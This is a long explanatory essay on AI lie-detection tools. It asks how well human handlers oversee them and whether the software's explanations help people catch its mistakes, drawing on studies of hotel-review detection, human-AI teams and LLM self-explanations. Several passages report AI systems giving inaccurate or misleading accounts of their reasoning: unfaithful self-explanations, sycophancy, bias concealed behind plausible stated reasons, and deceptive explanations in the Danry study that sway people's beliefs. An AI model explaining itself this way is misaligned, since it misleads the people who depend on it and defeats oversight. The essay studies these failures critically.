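People improve on software's results in some tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

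People and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The results depended strongly on which of them was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

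Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. People recognised birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

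Text detectors outperform people in published tests of lie detection, so this research gives little reason to expect a person to improve on a detector by reading the same statement. But results varied widely across the 106 experiments, so the average cannot predict how a particular group of handlers will do.

A person's information may matter as much as her skill. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who could adjust a model's estimates about students were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 when the estimates were final. They were also slightly less likely to change estimates with large errors than those with small ones (60% versus 64%). But they had the same nine facts about each student as the model, so they had no way to tell which students had done far better or worse than those facts suggested.

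The handler who rereads the driver's statement is in a similar position. If she checks the repair invoice or calls a witness, she gains information the detector lacked and has a real chance of noticing its mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better than people. Only three experiments in their analysis divided the work in advance, and their average gain was small enough to be due to chance.

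Practice may also help, as long as people find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same body of research and reports tentative evidence of better results in studies where participants were told the outcomes of their decisions. It also notes that participants had little opportunity to learn in most studies.

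In lie detection, this feedback is hard to get and often one-sided. A handler who refuses an honest claim may never learn of her mistake if the customer gives up. The police lieutenant's perfect record may have had a similar cause, since a polygraph examiner doesn't automatically find out when someone who failed was telling the truth. An insurer could give its handlers better feedback by investigating a random sample of claims, including refused ones, and showing them the results.

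### Can human oversight make a bad detector acceptable?

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they can't. Requiring oversight can then do harm by creating a false sense of security and legitimizing faulty algorithms. An agency that would never let a detector reject claims automatically might buy the same detector if an officer has to confirm each rejection. Agudo and colleagues cite Green for the related point that judging the accuracy of an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own.

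Some experimental evidence supports this concern. Sele and Chugunova found that people chose a statistical model over an equally accurate person 66% of the time when its estimate was final, and about 73% of the time when they could adjust it. Being able to adjust the estimate also made people more confident in the predictions they submitted, although those predictions were slightly less accurate. But the participants were choosing a source of advice for themselves, and an agency deciding whether to buy a detector may behave differently.

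Oversight can also shift blame. Agudo and colleagues observe that people tend to credit the algorithm when a system works and to blame the human overseer when it fails. The overseer may then take the blame for a verdict she had neither the time nor the information to question.

In the estimate for 10,000 claims, acting automatically on every flag led to 3,800 false accusations, compared with 2,280 when people had full control. This is a good reason to keep a person in a system already in use, but it does not address Green's objection, which is about adopting such systems. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. He does not argue for automatic decisions.

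Professionals might do better than the online volunteers and students in most of these experiments, because they have more information and may have more experience of similar cases. But experience has not made police officers or judges noticeably better at telling lies from truths, and Sele and Chugunova suggest that experts might rely even less on accurate advice than their participants did. A supplier that promises effective human oversight should therefore have to show results from the people who will provide it.

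The most persuasive reply is that a person can listen to the accused, which has value even if it does not raise average accuracy. This benefit depends on the handler having the authority to reverse the verdict and the time to look at the driver's evidence. Drivers could have the same benefit if the insurer had no detector, so it is a stronger reason to keep the handler than to buy the software.

An insurer can test whether its handlers correct the detector's mistakes by giving them past claims that investigators have independently resolved, with the detector's score attached. It would then compare how often handlers overrule mistaken flags with how often they overrule correct ones. If the two rates are nearly equal, the handlers are not correcting its mistakes, however often they disagree with the detector.

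## What reasons a system should give

A handler can overrule mistaken flags more often than correct ones only if something helps her tell them apart, and a score alone doesn't. If the driver in the insurance example gets a 24, the handler knows at most how often flags at that level are correct, and that figure is the same for every claimant with a 24. She can follow the flag, ignore it, or start an investigation without knowing what to look for.

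Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. They use a maze as an example. If software reports only that the maze has a way out, a person would have to solve the maze herself to check, so in practice she has to either trust the software or disregard it. If the software also draws the route, she can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

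In the insurance example, a repair invoice that predates the accident can play the same role. The handler can open it to check whether the software misread the date and, if it didn't, ask the driver about the invoice.

A lack of reasons may also make people ignore a detector. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people in their 2025 experiment resisted very confident accusations partly because the detector gave too little justification, but the experiment did not test whether explanations would have helped.

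### Better decisions, fair treatment and accountability

An insurer may want reasons to help its claims handlers make better decisions, to treat the accused fairly, or to let someone hold it to account afterwards. A reason that serves one of these purposes may not serve another.

Suppose the garage tells the handler by phone that it never repaired the car. The call helps her decide, because she can ask for the garage's records. But if the insurer doesn't tell the driver about the call, the driver can't point out that the garage has two branches and the handler rang the wrong one.

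Fair treatment requires a reason that the accused can understand and dispute, whether or not the law entitles them to an explanation. *What were you thinking?*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, argues that correlations do not help people understand why a system judged them as it did. It describes explanation between people as a dialogue in which a skilled communicator works out what the other person has misunderstood. If the driver is told "Claims worded like yours are often false", she has nothing to dispute, because that may well be true of the other claims.

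An auditor holding a system to account looks at thousands of decisions and needs to know which features affect the scores. A list of feature weights might show that the detector counts short, simple sentences as signs of lying, and so disadvantages people who write in a second language. That could be a good reason to stop using the detector, even though the same list would hardly help a handler with a single claim. Fok and Weld likewise think that explanations of how a model works may suit debugging and audits better than individual decisions.

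### One statement explained in five ways

Suppose the driver writes this:

> On Tuesday 9 June I was leaving the shopping centre at half past five. I stopped at the red light and set off when it turned green. Another car came through from the side, hit the back of mine and just drove off. It all happened really fast. The garage replaced my bumper on Thursday.

Her account is true, but she has attached the wrong invoice, for an earlier repair on 4 June.

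**Highlighted words and feature weights.** In a linear model, each feature of the text has a weight and the score is their sum. With invented weights, the driver's 24 could come about like this:

| Feature of the statement | Points towards "deceptive" |
|---|---|
| Names no other people | +15 |
| Gives few details of place | +11 |
| Uses vague words ("just", "really") | +6 |
| Gives a time of day | −8 |
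| Score | 24 |

The software can also mark the weights on the text. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) highlighted the ten most heavily weighted words in hotel reviews. One version used darker shades for heavier weights. They did not show whether each word counted for or against the review being genuine, because that would have revealed the model's verdict. In the driver's statement, such highlighting could mark "half past five" along with "just" and "really", although the time counts in her favour.

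More complex models have no such simple list of weights. A method called LIME instead fits a linear model that imitates the detector on statements similar to the one in question, so the linear model's weights are approximate.

**Similar past cases.** Lai and Tan also showed people two reviews from the training data, the genuine one and the deceptive one most similar to the review being judged. The handler would see two old claims about hit-and-run accidents, one honest and one fraudulent. But accounts of hit-and-runs resemble each other whether or not the accident happened, and the insurer may have labelled the old claims wrongly.

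A system could report **the smallest change that would reverse its output**. With the invented weights, if the driver named another person and described the place, her score would fall by 26 points to −2, and she would pass at a threshold of 0. This is precise information about the detector, but a fraudster could make the same edit, and the edit doesn't change what happened in the accident.

**General guidelines on cues.** The screen could list signs of lying for the handler to look for. *The simple words that can expose any liar* (King, 2026), for example, recommends listening for repetition, but the driver doesn't repeat herself. The same list would appear beside every claim, so it couldn't explain why the detector flagged this one.

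**A written rationale.** A language model could write that the driver is vague about the other car, that her account sounds rehearsed and that the invoice predates the accident. This reads like a colleague's opinion and is probably the easiest of the five to follow, but the handler can check only the point about the invoice against a record.

### Cue explanations and checkable reasons

"The statement gives few details" is a cue explanation, because it names a feature statistically linked to lying. "The invoice is dated five days before the accident" is a checkable reason. The handler can confirm that the statement gives few details, but she still won't know whether the statement is true, since honest people can also give few details.

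Even a good cue is weak evidence. According to *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021), the total amount of detail is the best of the frequently studied verbal cues. Honest people give more detail than liars, by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. If the amounts for both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify about 61% of statements correctly. A statement below the cutoff is then about 1.55 times as likely to come from a liar as from an honest person. If 5% of all statements are lies, a statement below the cutoff still has a less than 8% chance of being one. Vrij and colleagues add that practitioners often tell them the cue is not useful.

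The handler shouldn't add even this small amount to the score, because the score already reflects the lack of detail. If she reads "24", then "few details", and feels more certain, she is using the same evidence twice.

Software that counts checkable details can blur the distinction between a cue to lying and evidence about a claim. Harvey, Vrij and colleagues, in *Insurance Based Lie Detection*, define a detail as verifiable if it concerns something done with or witnessed by an identifiable person, recorded on CCTV, or documented, for instance by a card payment. Honest people mention more such details than liars on average, by 0.49 standard deviations in *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) and by 0.42 in *The Verifiability Approach*, a meta-analysis by Palena, Caso and colleagues. Loconte and colleagues convert the 0.49 to an accuracy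 of about 60%. The count is therefore one more cue, and a driver who names no witness may have been alone. A detail becomes evidence about a claim when someone checks it, for instance by contacting the witness or looking at the footage.

This cue does have the unusual advantage that an insurer can tell customers about it. Harvey and colleagues had 80 volunteers write insurance claims, half about a real loss and half about an invented one. Before writing, all of them read that liars avoid verifiable details and that an analyst would look for such details. In earlier experiments that Harvey and colleagues cite, honest people who were told this gave more verifiable details, while liars did not. A liar can easily add a colour or a smell to a story, but inventing a witness is risky. The instruction might have prompted the honest driver to mention her card payment to the garage, which the handler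 could have checked.

Checkable reasons are often wrong, especially when a language model writes them. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that a large share of the false positives in one collection came with explanations that cited contradictions or logical inconsistencies. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small language models which fact was missing from the profile of a candidate they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact. A handler can catch such mistakes by rereading the text, but she has no similar way to discover that a cue has misled her about an honest person.

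A real contradiction does not prove a lie either, so the handler still has to ask the driver about the invoice. If the driver sends the right one, this reason for suspicion is gone, but she could still have overstated the damage. Some lies also leave no record. An insurer may be unable to check a claim about pain, and a border guard may be unable to check a traveller's intentions. When neither the system nor the person using it can find a checkable reason, they should report that rather than offer a cue instead.

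A cue can still suggest a question. If the statement is vague about the other car, the handler can ask what the driver remembers of it, and the answer may lead to camera footage. Biometric Update reports a similar aim for SensAI Veritas, whose software uses physical responses to identify topics or answers for further review. Flagging a topic or answer is more useful than giving one score for a whole interview, because the officer knows what to ask about. But a traveller can't rebut a change in her heart rate, so any reason for an accusation has to come from what the questioning reveals.

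A text detector may also fail to show the handler where the lie is. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) used mostly true statements with lies embedded in them. The deception score from a model based on Llama-3 had a correlation of only 0.10 with the number of lies in a statement. A score so weakly related to the number of lies is a poor guide to where they are, and highlighted words may well fall on true sentences.

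### Does the stated reason describe how the score arose?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to people. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) points out that a plausible explanation need not be faithful. The table of invented weights is faithful because its numbers add up to the score, but nothing guarantees that a language model's rationale is faithful.

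*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt a language model's explanation of its verdict. The model generates the explanation by the same process as the verdict, without access to information about how it reached that verdict. Asking for an explanation may also change the verdict. And the model may produce a coherent but misleading account because it is biased, makes things up or tends to tell users what they want to hear.

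One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change a single word in the input. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and judges this generous. A researcher then inserts "secretly". If the model's judgement changes but its new explanation doesn't mention the secrecy, the explanation has left out something that affected the judgement. An insurer could run the same kind of test by changing the driver's name or adding a few spelling mistakes.

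The results of such research are not all bad. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models from 2025 on tasks such as judging whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer in a similar case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. If the explanation reveals the model's criteria, the predictions should improve. The researchers divided the improvement by the largest one possible:

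gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, so they contained some information about how the models decide.

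But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, so anyone who had relied on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

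None of these tasks involved detecting lies. In lie detection, Miah and colleagues found that language models' rationales refer to vagueness, missing detail, indirect answers and fillers such as "um". These cues match well-known theories of deception, which makes the rationales plausible. But a model trained on texts about those theories could produce such rationales regardless of what caused its verdict.

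Rastogi tested stated reasons more directly, by adding the fact that a model had said was missing and asking it to choose again. In one of three runs, this made the model switch to the rejected candidate more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the other two runs did not confirm the effect. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence caused more switches when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticized than to one it hadn't mentioned. Larger models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed edits meant to reverse their own outputs, and the share that worked rose 12 points with each doubling in model size.

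After the driver sends the right invoice, the insurer's handler can run a similar test by submitting the corrected file to the detector. If it still flags her, the invoice date was not the only cause of the flag, and perhaps not a cause at all.

An unfaithful explanation may not matter much for the decision on this one claim. Fok and Weld argue that such an explanation can still help someone decide if it lets her verify the answer. For example, she can check whether the invoice has the wrong date, regardless of why the software flagged it.

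Whether the stated reasons actually produced the score matters a lot for accountability. Suppose an insurer's detector mainly reacts to non-native English but always cites some discrepancy in the documents. The insurer's files would then contain a respectable reason for every flag and no sign of the bias. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, who study how to create and detect misleading explanations, warn that sellers may have a financial incentive to supply them. An auditor should therefore alter the statements and see how the scores change, rather than rely on the stated reasons.

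### If demanding reasons costs accuracy

A supplier could fairly object that the most accurate detector may be one nobody can explain, and that the extra mistakes of a simpler one also harm people. A detector that used only one cue would be easy to explain, but Loconte and colleagues put the accuracy of single verbal cues at about 55%.

Using simpler models that combine several cues seems to reduce accuracy only a little. In the same review, transformer-based models, a complex kind of neural network, were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simpler statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly used without further training, were 1.2 points less accurate.

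Even 3.5 points can affect many people. Suppose an explainable detector is right about 70% of lies and 70% of truths, and an opaque one is right about 73.5% of each. An insurer runs both on 10,000 claims, 5% of them lies:

| | Explainable detector | Opaque detector |
|---|---|---|
| Liars flagged | 350 | 368 |
| Honest people flagged | 2,850 | 2,518 |
| Precision | 11% | 13% |

When little is at stake, the insurer should prefer the opaque detector. If a flag leads only to a request for a receipt, an honest customer can settle the matter by sending it. With the opaque detector, about 330 fewer honest customers would have to do so, and those who did would gain little from an explanation of the score. The insurer would still need to compare error rates between groups.

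Refusing a claim, however, requires a precision of 91% if a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed lie, and neither detector comes close. The insurer therefore needs other evidence whichever detector it uses, and it can base the reason it gives the driver on that evidence. Loconte and colleagues recommend simpler models based on psychological theory for high-stakes uses, even if they are somewhat less accurate. But these models' explanations would still be cues. A checkable reason for the refusal matters more, and the insurer could give one even if an opaque detector had prompted the investigation.

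The objection would be harder to answer if an opaque detector were far more accurate than any that exists today. Suppose it correctly flagged 400 liars and wrongly flagged only 20 honest customers. If investigators could find checkable evidence against only a quarter of the liars, requiring such evidence would protect the 20 honest customers but let 300 liars keep the money. If one false accusation is as bad as ten missed lies, protecting 20 customers justifies missing only 200 lies, so the requirement would do more harm than good.

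The insurer should still require a checkable reason before refusing a claim, because those 20 people would otherwise have no way to clear themselves. This is an argument about fairness rather than accuracy, and an insurer that accepts it should admit that it will pay some false claims as a result.

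## How far explanations improve human decisions

Most experiments on explanations have tested cues rather than reasons people can check. In those closest to lie detection, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, with help from highlighted words, similar past cases or general guidelines. They usually did better with this help, but much of the gain seems to have come from following the software more often, which is useful only when the software is right.

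### Hotel reviews with and without the software's verdict

Lai and Tan used the 1,600 Chicago hotel reviews described earlier, half of them genuine and half invented for pay. They trained a linear classifier on 80% of the reviews, and it correctly labelled 87% of the remaining 320.

Online workers then judged those 320 reviews. Each display had its own group of 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each after three practice ones. They earned 5 cents a review and a bonus of 2 cents for each correct answer. Their accuracy depended heavily on what they saw:

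| Display | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Classifier alone | 87% |

Some groups saw an explanation without the verdict, and it helped them only slightly. The improvement over seeing the review alone was statistically significant for people shown highlighted words, but not for those shown similar reviews. The small gain from highlighting may have come from the practice reviews. One of these was an invented review with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant described looking for the same pattern afterwards.

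When people could see the classifier's verdict, highlighting words in the review raised their accuracy by 10.6 points. A sentence about the classifier's accuracy raised theirs by 12.7 points, although it was the same for every review and could not help them understand any particular one.

Lai and Tan also tried highlighting words at random, which explains nothing. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the data and estimated the gain from each display over the verdict alone. Real highlights added 10 points, similar reviews 8 and random highlights 7. The estimates are uncertain by three or four points either way, but random highlights clearly helped. People followed the verdict more often with real highlights than with random ones (78.7% against 73.4%), so the choice of words had some effect.

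Some participants were falsely told that the classifier was only 50% accurate, which would have made it useless. They still followed it more than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. When the statement also said that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times", participants followed it about 10 percentage points less often, and their accuracy and trust were close to those of people who had seen no figure. An insurer that tells its handlers how accurate a detector is should therefore express the accuracy as a count of cases, because even a low percentage may otherwise make them follow the detector more.

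### Why "Chicago" counts against a reviewer

Highlighting words may do little on its own because people cannot see why the words matter. In these hotel reviews, for example, the word "Chicago" is a sign that a review is fake. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) suggest in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests name specific places.

The cue is valid for this collection, but it looks senseless to someone reading a single review. Many real guests also write "Chicago", and the difference in frequency between real and fake reviews is visible only across hundreds of them. In interviews, all 12 participants who had learned from highlighted examples were confused about why the words counted. One could find no "rhyme or reason" in them. Several memorised the words and searched for them in later reviews.

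Knowing why a cue works also helps a reader notice when it no longer applies. In a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" may be part of a precise comparison with an earlier trip. A reader who knows why the word mattered could ignore it there, but one who had only memorised it would treat it as a sign of deception, as would a classifier trained only on reviews of Chicago hotels.

Lai and colleagues therefore tried teaching people before testing them. Some participants read guidelines drawn from research. One guideline said that fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, while genuine ones say more about the bathroom or the location. Others worked through ten examples with highlighted words, and one group did both. When they then judged reviews without help, all the trained groups averaged around 60% accuracy. Only two of the five tutorials, the guidelines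 and a set of random examples, produced a statistically significant improvement over no training. Examples chosen by an algorithm to cover the important words were no better than random ones.

In a second experiment, all participants first took a tutorial. Highlighting words in a single colour made no reliable difference, but accuracy rose to about 70% when red marked words typical of invented reviews and green marked words typical of genuine ones. Also showing participants the classifier's verdict, its accuracy or the guidelines did not reliably improve their performance further.

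Lai and colleagues see coloured highlights as a way to help people while leaving them more of the decision, because the screen doesn't show the classifier's verdict. But the colours come close to revealing it. In the example they print, seven of the ten highlighted words are red and the verdict is "deceptive", so a participant could have decided by counting colours, without thinking about the hotel.

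Their third experiment compared the linear classifier with BERT. BERT was more accurate on its own (90.9% against 86.3%), but people did better with highlights from the linear classifier. An insurer choosing between two detectors should therefore compare how well its handlers do with each, because the more accurate detector could lead to worse decisions.

These early results come from two classifiers that predate today's large language models, which can write a paragraph of reasons instead of colouring words. The classifiers' accuracy may also come partly from recognising paid writing. In later research, explanations do not look much more useful in general. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve how well people decided.

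### Telling help from compliance

An explanation can raise accuracy by helping people recognise the software's mistakes or by persuading them to follow its advice more often. Average accuracy doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers have to look separately at cases where the software was right and cases where it was wrong. If an explanation helps people recognise mistakes, they reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting much more of the right advice, but if it only makes them more compliant, they accept more of both.

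Suppose a detector is right about 80 statements out of 100, and handlers without an explanation follow its advice 60% of the time, whether or not it is right. A persuasive explanation raises this to 80% for right and wrong advice alike. A checkable one raises it to 70% for right advice and lowers it to 20% for wrong advice. The last two columns apply the same rates to 100 flags in a setting where lies are rare, so that only 10 of the flags are correct. All the numbers are invented:

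| | Correct decisions, of 100 | Liars accused, of 10 flagged | Honest people accused, of 90 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 6 | 54 |
| Persuasive explanation | 68 | 8 | 72 |
| Checkable explanation | 72 | 7 | 18 |

In a laboratory test, the two explanations would look almost equally good, with 68 and 72 correct decisions. At the insurer, the persuasive explanation would lead to 18 more false accusations for every two extra liars caught, while the checkable one would prevent 36 false accusations.

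Lai and Tan's totals allow a rough version of this test. With highlighted words, people followed 78.7% of the classifier's verdicts and were right 72.5% of the time. Someone who followed 78.7% of the verdicts at random would be right about 71% of the time:

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

Participants' ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones therefore added only about one point. The same totals imply that they followed about 79% of the right verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan report that this difference could be due to chance. Participants gained from the highlights mainly because they deferred more to a classifier that was far better at the task than they were.

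### When people and software are about equally good

When the software is right 87% of the time and people are right half the time, people can easily become more accurate by following it more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by choosing tasks and examples on which people and the software were about equally accurate.

Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The software was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. After each answer, participants learned whether they were correct. Those judging reviews earned a bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so they could not earn it by just copying the software.

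The comparison group saw the software's answer and its confidence. This is a stricter test than comparing explanations with no help, because it separates the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the answer. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either the people or the software alone. When the software also highlighted the words behind its answer, accuracy was 88%. Explanations, even those written by a person, did not reliably improve accuracy on the book reviews or logic questions either.

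On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more willing to accept the software's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects offset each other on average.

The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the answer improved accuracy by about 5% in the cases where the software was wrong. Most people could spot the software's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on it less after seeing obvious mistakes. The same effect is unlikely in lie detection, because a wrong flag on an honest statement rarely looks wrong to a reader, and a handler seldom learns the truth straight after deciding.

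Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for both answers, with positive words in one colour and negative words in another. People accepted less wrong advice than when they saw only one side, but also less correct advice. A third version showed both sides only when the software's confidence was low. It seemed to help people rely on the advice more appropriately, but it did not reliably improve final accuracy. A lie detector that showed both sides would list the evidence for honesty as well as the evidence for deception. That might make handlers pause over a flag, but they would still need a way to find out which side was right.

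Guo and colleagues offer a reason why highlights appeared to help people spot invented hotel reviews but not judge the tone of reviews. People could already judge tone, so they learned almost nothing new from the highlights, but they were poor at spotting invented reviews and had more to learn. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because random highlights also raised accuracy on the hotel reviews even though people could learn nothing from them.

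### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

A language model can write fluent reasons for a wrong verdict as easily as for a right one. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how such reasons affect people's beliefs.

In one study, GPT-3, an early large language model, completed sentences beginning "This is FALSE because..." or "This is TRUE because..." for true and false statements. The verdict came first, and the model supplied reasons to fit it. A detector that flags a statement and then prompts a language model to justify the flag would work in much the same way.

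The 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw the AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. One of the printed trivia examples seems to have its answer backwards, since it treats the claim that aircraft black boxes are black as true when they are in fact orange. The results for headlines are therefore safer to use:

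| | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | Belief rose by 0.71 points | Belief rose by another 0.32 |
| True headlines | Belief fell by 1.72 points | Belief fell by another 0.72 |

The second row is closer to a false accusation, because the software labels a true statement false. Most of the harm to people's judgments came from the verdict, and a well-written reason added to it. However, rating a headline is easier than accusing a person, and nobody lost money or a reputation because of these ratings.

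The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that deceptive AI is more convincing than honest AI. Danry and colleagues found that people changed their ratings more after a misleading explanation than after an honest one. But someone who first rates a true headline 4 on the five-point scale can move up by only one point and down by three. If people's first ratings were mostly right, misleading explanations had more room to change them. The researchers also did not preregister this comparison.

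Few personal qualities protected people from misleading explanations. People who did well on a test of careful reasoning were not reliably less affected, and those who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a misleading explanation. An insurer should therefore not assume that confident, experienced handlers will recognize a misleading explanation.

Danry and colleagues found that misleading explanations for false headlines were less convincing when the stated facts did not support the verdict. They found no reliable effect for true headlines, so there is little evidence that people would be less likely to disbelieve an honest claimant when the system's argument is weak. They also selected the better explanations from GPT-3's output, so an unfiltered system might be less persuasive, although newer models could well be more persuasive.

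### Making people think before they follow

People may accept bad advice because they don't study the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people form a general impression of the software's competence and treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. The researchers tested three ways of making people think harder. One required a decision before the advice appeared, another made people wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only on request.

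The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, from a list of about ten, along with a substitute for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. The results for picking the right ingredient were:

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
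| One of the three designs that made people think | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice and explanation at once almost never found the right answer, although about half of those without AI did. The designs that made people think helped somewhat, but people using them still did much worse than those without AI. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the explanation.

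Overall accuracy was about the same with and without these designs because people also became more reluctant to follow good advice. Judging from the averages, people using these designs were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% when the advice and explanation appeared at once. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, so this 5-point loss roughly cancelled the 19-point gain on the meals it got wrong.

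The balance would be very different if most flags were wrong. If only 10 flags in 100 were correct and the same rates applied, the insurer would on average lose half a correct accusation and avoid about 17 mistaken ones. Those rates come from people judging food, so the example shows only why an unchanged average can hide a worthwhile improvement.

Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three designs, so their results don't show that deciding first works best. In the criminal-case experiments by Agudo and colleagues, judging before seeing the software's assessment did not reliably improve final verdicts. Asking a handler to record her own view first takes little effort and may help, but it gives an honest claimant only weak protection.

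It may also be unpopular. In the meal experiment, the more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. In the hotel experiments, nine in ten people who had both guidelines and examples called the tutorial useful, but they judged reviews no better than people with other tutorials. So a supplier's survey showing that handlers like its explanations is not evidence that the explanations improve their decisions.

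### Explanations that people can check

Making people think harder about the software's answer helps only if the explanation gives them a way to check it. Fok and Weld use this to explain why results differ so much between experiments. They listed 29 decision tasks from earlier research and noted whether the explanation let people verify the answer. It did in five, including mazes and trivia questions with a quoted source, and in all five, people using the software did better than either people or the software alone.

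In 21 of the other 24 tasks, people and software together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. These included both hotel-review studies and a fraud-detection study in which people were shown which features had influenced the software. In the remaining three, the combination did better than either alone, but it also did so without explanations.

This pattern fits the theory closely, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known. All five successes also involved questions whose answers people could confirm. People can seldom confirm whether a stranger's statement is a lie, so successes with mazes and trivia are weak evidence about how often a lie detector could find a reason worth checking.

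They compare checking an explanation to checking the solution to a hard mathematical problem, which may take a long time to find but little time to confirm. However, the check only covers the solution proposed. If a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but there may still be another way out. Similarly, disproving one reason for suspicion does not show that the driver's claim is honest, though the handler can drop an unsupported accusation without showing that.

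Guo and colleagues disagree that an explanation must let people verify the answer. They begin with an ideal reader who has the whole statement and knows how every feature relates to lying. An explanation computed from the statement and the verdict gives this reader no new information. It can help real people only by drawing their attention to something they would have missed or misused. On this view, even a general warning that the software is unreliable could improve decisions by prompting people to go back to their own information.

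For an insurer, both arguments are reasons not to use highlighted words as explanations. A note about the invoice date fits both arguments, because it points to something the handler may have overlooked and can confirm. A note that 9 out of 10 flags are wrong doesn't show whether the driver is lying, but it could prompt the handler to ring the garage. The results with false accuracy statements are a reason to test the wording of such a note before using it.

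### Which displays helped, and with which errors

Several displays raised accuracy, but the evidence that they helped people catch the software's mistakes is much thinner:

| Display | Effect on accuracy | When the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words beside a verdict, hotel reviews | About 10 points higher than with the verdict alone | People followed about 74% of wrong verdicts |
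| Red and green highlights after a tutorial, hotel reviews | About 70%, compared with 60% after a tutorial alone | Not reported separately |
| Explanation beside an answer and its confidence | No reliable change | Worse on beer reviews and logic questions, better on book reviews |
| Making people decide first, wait or ask | No reliable change from showing advice and explanation at once | 27% correct instead of 8% |

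None of these experiments reports how often people accused honest writers with and without an explanation. The hotel studies count genuine reviews judged false and invented reviews judged genuine together in a single accuracy figure. An explanation could therefore have raised accuracy by helping people catch more invented reviews, while also leading them to reject more genuine ones. The only result close to a measure of false accusations is the one for true headlines, which people judged less accurately when given explanations.

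A direct test would show some handlers only the verdict, others an explanation citing cues and others a reason they could check, then count how many honest people each group accused. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, judges who always saw the prediction accused 24% of honest authors. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from that rate to 18%, researchers would need about 720 independent judgements of honest statements in each group.

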